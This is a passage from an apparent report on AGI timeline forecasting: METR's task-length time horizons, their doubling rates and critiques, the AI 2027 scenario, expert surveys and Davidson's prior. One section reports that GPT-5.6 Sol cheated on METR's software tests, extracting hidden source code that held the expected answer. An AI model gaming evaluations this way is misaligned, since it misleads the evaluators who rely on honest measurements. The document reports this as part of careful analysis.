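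He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true probability should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The 20% figure assumes that every order of magnitude is equally likely, and nothing in biology supports that assumption. With Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP as the upper limit, the same formula gives 27%. Erdil is right that a list of present abilities is a poor guide to new ones, but his alternative still depends on a biological threshold and a forecast that computation will grow a thousandfold in five years.

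## METR's task-length trend and the dates built on it

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra extrapolated computing power and then had to argue that ability would follow. Since March 2025, many forecasters have extrapolated ability itself, using a measure called the time horizon from METR, the evaluation group that studied Anthropic's progress. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It has grown from about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT to about a working week in the autumn of 2026.

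### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a particular type of file from a list of four, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact takes a minute, writing a script to convert data between formats takes about an hour, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. Software scores every answer.

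To find out how long a task is, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. People often fail too. Of 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task of length t, α reflects its ability, and β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p = 0.5.

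A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; AI systems are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a system may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

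A forecaster who uses METR's task-length trend doesn't have to estimate the brain's computing power or argue that software will catch up with hardware, but still has to choose a threshold task length and explain why AI that reaches it would be human-level. The trend also doesn't show what causes it, so a halt in spending could flatten it without warning.

### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first four rows of the table come from that update and predate a correction that METR made in March.

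| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
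| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work-week | – |

The doubling time depends on where the series starts. It is 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The doubling time also depends on the tasks used, and the old set gave 109 days for the period since 2024.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, estimates from recent models that time horizons are doubling every three and a half months. But it predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) accounts for a sizable share of spending on computation. This gives a specific reason to expect a slowdown, which fitting a line to past results can't do. So far, though, forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 in January and wrote a month later, in *I underestimated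 AI capabilities again*, that those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

METR's latest measurements, which use longer and more open-ended tasks, appeared on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work-week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

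This gives a rough test of the earlier rates. METR published a 16-hour horizon for Mythos in May 2026, and reaching 40 hours from there takes 1.3 doublings. That would happen in early September at 89 days per doubling, mid-October at four months, and late January 2027 at 196 days. Astra came out on 3 September, which favours the faster rates. The test is only rough because 16 hours was a lower bound for Mythos and METR has since changed the tasks.

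### Dates for a work-month and a work-year

Forecasters often extend the trend to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, or to 2,000 hours, a year of it. From 16 hours, the formula for converting growth into a date gives

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings and log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7.0 doublings

Counted from May 2026, the waits are:

| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.8 years (early 2027) | 1.7 years (early 2028) |
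| 4 months | 1.1 years (mid-2027) | 2.3 years (autumn 2028) |
| 196 days | 1.8 years (early 2028) | 3.7 years (early 2030) |

If we start instead from 40 hours in September 2026 and use the new doubling time of 3.6 months, the trend reaches tasks of one work-month in April 2027 and one work-year in May 2028. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that it would reach one work-month between late 2028 and early 2031.

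When growth is this fast, measurement errors shift the dates less. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the dates would slip by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months per doubling. At Moravec's doubling time of 12 to 24 months, a tenfold error meant a shift of three to seven years. But all these dates assume that the trend continues for up to seven more doublings. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on software economics that uses the same two thresholds, describes its dates as extrapolations that hold only if the fitted trend continues.

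### Why a year-long task isn't human-level AI

Nobody has shown that a system with a horizon of a month or a year would match people across intellectual tasks. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a system can automate all jobs.

METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A year of a newcomer's work might therefore take an experienced employee only three to ten weeks.

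METR's tasks cover a small part of what people do. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If a system could do a year's work in programming but its horizon in another field was a thousand times shorter, it could do only two-hour tasks there. That horizon would have to double ten more times to reach a year's work.

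A year of work is also rarely a single year-long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them. Much of an employee's year consists of such shorter jobs, so AI with a time horizon of days could take over a large part of it. But a system that can finish year-long projects might still be poor at deciding which ones are worth starting. Human-level AI could therefore arrive before time horizons reach a work-year, or well after.

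Results on judgement suggest that the second possibility is a real one. METR (2026) included a test of conceptual reasoning when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models scored the arguments worse than people did.

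Software can check the answers to all the tasks in the original set. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on tasks like these, so METR may have been measuring AI where it improves fastest. To check for this, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messy tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This is some evidence that the trend extends beyond tidy problems, although even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically.

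### Succeeding half the time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability "at all". Few employers would keep a programmer who failed half of their assignments.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are about a fifth as long as those at 50%. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

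If the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon, requiring 80% success delays every date by 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at four months per doubling. On METR's type of curve, the same ratio implies a 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A system with a 50% horizon of sixteen hours would have a 99% horizon of about five minutes. Requiring 99% success would delay every date by 7.7 doublings, or two and a half years.

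METR hasn't measured 99% horizons, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects those horizons to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. So Marcus's objection is a good reason to move the dates later, by an amount that depends on the job, but it doesn't show that growth will slow.

### Too few long tasks, and a model that cheated

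To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. The range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

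Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Five of the 228 were designed to take 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable.

Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol's horizon was anywhere from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

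If task length doubles every four months, a forecaster who started from the lower figure would expect it to reach a work-year in December 2028, while one who started from 270 hours would expect that in June 2027 and would think it had already passed a work-month. METR accepts neither figure as a reliable measure of what Sol can do.

Even a precise horizon may be a distorted measure of ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, letting difficulty for AI rise with task length along any curve. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

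They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But their result makes it harder to say what another doubling would mean, because nobody knows how difficulty rises with length for tasks that take months. If a year-long project is barely harder than a month-long one, a small gain in ability could move the horizon from one to the other. If it is much harder, the horizon could stall while models keep improving.

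### The S-curve that the next models passed

*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, fits an S-curve to METR's own data and reports that the curve has already passed its inflection point. It also proposes a model in which basic and reasoning abilities improve at separate rates, and concludes that overall progress will reach an inflection point soon.

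A quantity on an S-curve can't double again once it passes its inflection point. If the horizon had reached that point by Claude Opus 4.5, at 5.3 hours, it could never exceed 10.7 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, at least 16 for Mythos and about 40 for Astra. The Opus 4.6 estimate is uncertain enough that it could be consistent with that limit, but the later results are hard to reconcile with it.

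The paper's stated goal was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and it doesn't claim to forecast rigorously itself. It has a point about fragility, but its own curve is at least as fragile. METR declines to fit S-curves to these data because early measurements leave the ceiling so uncertain.

### What agents do inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their AI agents succeed at the companies' own research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue against METR's trend. He estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

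A 33-fold gap is five doublings. At four months per doubling, it would delay the dates by 20 months if it stayed the same size. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend implies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more favourable picture at lower success rates:

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
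|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March at tasks half as long, so the horizon at those success rates had more than doubled in seven months. Fitting METR's type of curve to the figures gives roughly two doublings, close to METR's own pace. The October figures imply a 50% horizon of two to three hours, far below METR's work-week.

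AI agents thus show much lower ability in real research than in METR's tests, and the evidence on how fast that ability is growing is mixed. Both comparisons cover less than a year, and the work that researchers give their agents may have changed in that time. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

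### AI 2027

The best-known date built on the trend comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI automates programming in early 2027 and then AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

Time horizons rise faster in the scenario than in METR's trend. The scenario assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last, partly because someone who can carry out a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one. It also predicts that AI will speed up AI research. Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, like von Foerster's population curve.

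Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, as in one version of the forecast behind the scenario. Infinitely many doublings then fit into

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The starting point has little effect on the model's forecast. A system that starts at 16 hours reaches a work-year in 21 months. One that starts at one minute, almost a thousand times lower, takes 33 months, only a year longer. With a constant doubling time of four months, the lower start would add more than three years. A physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the model for this in June 2025 and argued that past data gave little support for such a curve. METR also found that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve.

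Early results fell behind the scenario. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the scenario's line reached four hours by the end of 2025, and called the result strong evidence against faster-than-exponential growth. No model reached four hours that year. But Naam gives four hours as the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, so AI reached that level in early 2026, only a few months late.

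METR's measurements have since fallen behind the scenario again. According to Naam, the scenario's chart shows AI completing tasks that take months by November 2026 and more than a year by the end of 2027. METR's new figure of a work-week, even at a 50% success rate, is at least two doublings short of the November 2026 level.

The authors have revised their dates in both directions. At the end of 2025 they published a new model that moved their forecast for the full automation of programming to around 2030 or a little later. Early in 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. In April they moved their dates earlier after concluding that horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months.

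A forecast should change with new evidence, but these revisions also show how much the date depends on the latest few models. One or two results can change the estimated doubling time by a month, which over seven doublings moves the forecast date for work-year tasks by seven months. Assuming acceleration magnifies the effect. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, adding a month to the first one delays the date when the projected task length becomes infinite by ten months.

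Supporters of the *AI 2027* scenario can also point to METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this is several months ahead of the scenario. That lead is uncertain, because METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

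### "5000 times more capable"

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that an economy built around growth makes advanced AI more dangerous. To show how fast AI is advancing, they fit an exponential to METR's 80% horizons from 2019 to 2025 and extend it to 2030. On that curve, AI would then be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

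The arithmetic is sound. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which take a little over seven years at seven months each. Growth at that rate from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would reach a factor of 5,000 in the spring of 2030.

The word "capable" is misleading here, because the 5,000-fold growth is in the length of tasks. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and 200 times that is about 83 hours. Under the projection, then, AI in 2030 will succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a newcomer two working weeks. That would be an important advance, but many human programmers can do the same, and nobody would call them 5,000 times as capable as a person who can only manage one-minute tasks.

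Other scales give very different numbers for the same progress. Naam reports that each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The 5,000-fold increase is therefore a gain of about 60 points on that index. Nguyen and Fithian's finding also rules out treating the 5,000-fold figure as a measure of ability, because some doublings of task length are much easier than others.

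The projection may even be too low as a forecast of task length. Naam gives four hours for Mythos. Reaching 83 hours from there would take 4.4 doublings, which at four months each would take until late 2027. O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but they give no reason to expect it to last until 2030, which makes this part of their paper exponentialism in Brooks's sense.

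## Dates from expert surveys and forecasters

A forecaster can ask people when they expect advanced AI to arrive instead of extending a curve. Researchers answer surveys, panels of experts forecast at regular intervals, and anyone can enter a date on an open forecasting platform. Current answers range from 2028 to 2098. Much of that range comes from different definitions of the event.

### How opinions become a date

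AI Impacts, which also reconstructed Kurzweil's calculation of 2045, runs the survey with the longest record. It has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. Its latest report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the responses date from December 2024.

The main survey question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two versions of the question. Some researchers estimate the chance that such machines will exist within a set number of years, and others estimate how many years it will take the chance to reach a set level, such as 50%. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. According to Portfolio's *Nem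 csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the year in which the average reaches 50% was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting near-term events. It published the results of its spring survey in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a date of 2047.

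On the open platform Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the policy research organisation RAND. Language models wrote most of the review's text under the direction of human researchers. By late July, Metaculus listed October 2032 for its "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one.

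The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said AGI already exists and another 24% expected it within two years.

| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
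| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Its superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
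| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes an easier set of tests | August 2028 |
| Cybernews' researchers | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 47% by October 2028 |

### Why the dates don't answer one question

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour it replaces. AI Impacts' definition is even harder to meet in two respects, because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet AI Impacts' date is eight years earlier than the 2050 given by the institute's experts, even though its respondents answered 16 months before the experts did. The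 definitions alone therefore don't explain the gap.

The condition attached to 2050 makes the gap wider. If there is an 80% chance that the panel agrees before 2100, and a 50% chance in that case that it does so by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so it passes 62.5% around 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but 2057 is a fairer figure to compare with AI Impacts' 2042.

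A machine could satisfy the institute's definition and still fail Metaculus's harder test because it had no robot that could build a model car. It could also pass Metaculus's tests without being able to replace most professionals. Sarma and colleagues point out that platforms need outcomes they can verify, which narrows the target and probably makes their dates earlier than those from surveys. Samotsvety (2023), a group of experienced forecasters, chose a hostile Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. This test is closer to Kurzweil's bet with Kapor than to any job-based definition.

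### A change of wording can move the date by decades

AI Impacts' two dates, 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, come from the same survey. They are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could also take over every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. The gap of 56 years is smaller than in previous rounds, when it was 105 years (2022) and 69 years (2023).

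Sarma and colleagues say the occupation date also requires economic deployment, but the question is when occupations could be automated, whether or not any employer automates them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, or may not be thinking carefully. The first explanation would also mean that respondents overlooked an instruction, included in the definition in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human.

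Smaller changes to a question also matter. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same event in different ways can move the date by 10 to 15 years, more than the five-year shift between AI Impacts' last two surveys. The five-year shift can still be informative because AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical, so a constant bias in the wording would affect both dates and leave most of the difference intact.

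Even reviewers can confuse the definitions. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues say AI Impacts' survey used a definition that only requires machines to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey and is much easier to meet than "every task".

The Forecasting Research Institute made a different mistake in 2025. It described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge them, and reported the answers as if they were probabilities. If panellists predict that a quarter of the panel will choose the fastest scenario, that doesn't mean they give it a 25% chance of coming true. They could all be certain that exactly a quarter would choose it. The institute revised the report after criticism, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Its newer AGI question asks for the probability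 that more than half the panel will agree, which avoids this error but is still a forecast of a vote.

### Who chooses to answer

For the latest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, down from 15% in 2023. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. If the 90% who did not reply hold different views, the results could be very inaccurate even with so many respondents.

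Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find respondents. This could make the date too late. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff were. But people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to enter the field or answer a survey about it, which would make the date too early.

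Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. In 2023 most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes bias between those groups less of a concern, but people who ignored the invitation might still have given different dates.

The forecasters on an open platform also change over time. Suppose 60 users expect AGI in 2050 and 40 expect it in 2030, so the median is 2050. If 30 new users join and all choose 2030, the median becomes 2030 even though nobody changed their mind. For this reason, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks how individual forecasters revise their dates.

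### Predictions that stay 20 years away

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. According to Sarma and colleagues, the pair found that forecasters tended to put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

A forecast that always puts AI 20 years away can be rational. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited, will always have a median arrival date about 20 years ahead. But such a forecaster learns nothing from each passing year, and the forecast gives little information about any particular date.

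AI Impacts' surveys don't follow this pattern. The wait until the 50% date fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The date therefore moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, whereas it would have moved eight years later if researchers had always answered "in 20 years". The last two waits fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range, as does the 24-year wait given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The surveys show that researchers have changed their minds, but not that their new date is more accurate.

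It is also unclear whose judgement deserves the most weight, and no group has a record of predicting AGI. AI researchers know the technology, but 80,000 Hours points out that publishing papers on one kind of algorithm is poor training for predicting the whole field. Superforecasters have good records, but on questions that resolve within a few years.

### What recent forecasts got wrong

Shorter forecasts can at least be compared with results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament on existential risk with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The tournament rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving persuasive reasons, according to Rose Hadshar and the institute. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The institute reports that superforecasters in the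 tournament had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

One surprise doesn't prove a group is badly calibrated, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. But the panel's forecasts in 2026 were also too low. In April and May, the institute asked the panel to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5.

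Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, somewhat below the four hours Naam gives. Going by published results, most of the growth predicted for eight months had happened in less than three weeks. The same unexpectedly fast progress could explain both misses, so they aren't fully independent evidence of excessive caution.

A median can also hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. If Patel is right that AI had already solved one by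 2026, the lowest quarter look much too cautious, while the median forecast was reasonable.

### Davidson's estimate without a trend

Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model added feedback to Cotra's forecast, took a different approach in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He asked what chance a person should give AGI if they knew little more than that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 without success. He called the answer a "semi-informative prior", a starting probability based on only a small part of the available evidence.

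The method is a form of reference-class forecasting, which estimates the chance of an event from how often similar events have happened. Suppose the chance of success in the first year of trying was 1/N. Each failed year is weak evidence that the problem is hard, so the estimated chance falls slowly. After n failed years, the probability of success within the next m years is

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

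This is Laplace's rule of succession when N = 2, a formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. When N = 1, it is the Lindy formula that Alexander applied to trends, and the trend that might end is continued failure.

Davidson chose N by looking at ambitious technologies that scientists had seriously tried to develop, inventions that had transformed society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He thought first-year chances between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 were reasonable and often used 1 in 300. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, researchers will have failed for 70 years, and the formula gives these probabilities:

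| Chance in the first year | AGI by the end of 2029 | AGI by the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.7% | 10% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

The starting date matters much less here than in Alexander's use of the Lindy formula. If serious attempts began in 2012 instead of 1956, the middle row's probability for 2045 would rise only from 4.9% to 5.7%. The reference class matters more, because someone who thinks AGI resembles an ordinary engineering project will choose a much higher first-year chance than someone who compares it with a famous conjecture. There is no rule for deciding which comparison is right.

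Davidson also tried versions in which each attempt was a certain amount of research work or computation instead of a calendar year. Unlike the calendar-year version, these depend on growth trends. Research work and computation both grow quickly, so many more attempts fit into the coming decades. Combining the versions, he arrived at a probability of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

That version also ignores everything AI systems can do, so a forecaster has to adjust it for that evidence. If recent progress is 20 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2029 as in one where it doesn't, the 0.8% in the middle row becomes about 14%. To be 90% sure that AGI will arrive by 2029, a forecaster would need evidence about 1,100 times as likely in the first world as in the second. The method shows how strong the evidence must be to support a given probability, but it can't measure how strong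 the evidence is.

### Whether judgement is independent of the trends

Sarma and colleagues compare surveys and platforms with the methods that extrapolate a quantity:

| Method | Result in the review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating task length | Week-long projects between late 2026 and the late 2020s | The link to general intelligence is unclear, and breaks in the trend are unpredictable |
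| Compute models | About 2050 in Cotra's report, about 2030 with newer data | Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude |
| Surveys | 2047, from the 2023 round | Answers depend on wording, and experts have no record on AGI |
| Platforms | About 2033 | Criteria are narrow, and users wait years for a result |

They have little confidence in any specific date but consider the general movement towards earlier dates a robust signal, especially because independent methods agree on it. However, they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead both to make the same errors.

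How much the agreement is worth depends on the correlation between the methods' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n methods are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Four methods with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.5 forecasts, but with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth only about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, and there are signs that it is high.

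Some forecasters say they rely on a trend. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and METR's graph is part of his basic argument. Treating his date and METR's trend as independent forecasts would count some of the same evidence twice. The largest shift in AI Impacts' surveys, from 2059 to 2047, came in the first round after the release of ChatGPT, and prediction markets also tend to move after major releases.

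The panel's short forecast also looks like an extrapolation. It rises from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, which is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, the doubling time METR published in 2025. The experts may have reached it in other ways, but their forecast only repeated METR's original trend and missed the recent acceleration.

The default settings of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model extrapolate past trends and give a median of 2036 for transformative AI, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. But those settings don't represent the overall views of Epoch AI's staff. Anyone who uses the model's output to make their own forecast has to decide how far to trust the trends.

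Over longer periods, the panel's experts do depart from the trend. They gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours and doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. To go from the experts' figure of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, it would have to double only about once every three years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is much closer to the trend.

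The two expert medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert expects exactly this slowdown. But the slowdown is what the experts' judgement adds to METR's curve. It could reflect good reasons, such as limits on spending or a shortage of training data, or just a habit of caution about large numbers. An eight-hour horizon before the end of 2027 would suggest that the experts had again been too cautious about the benchmark, though they could still be right that AGI is decades away.
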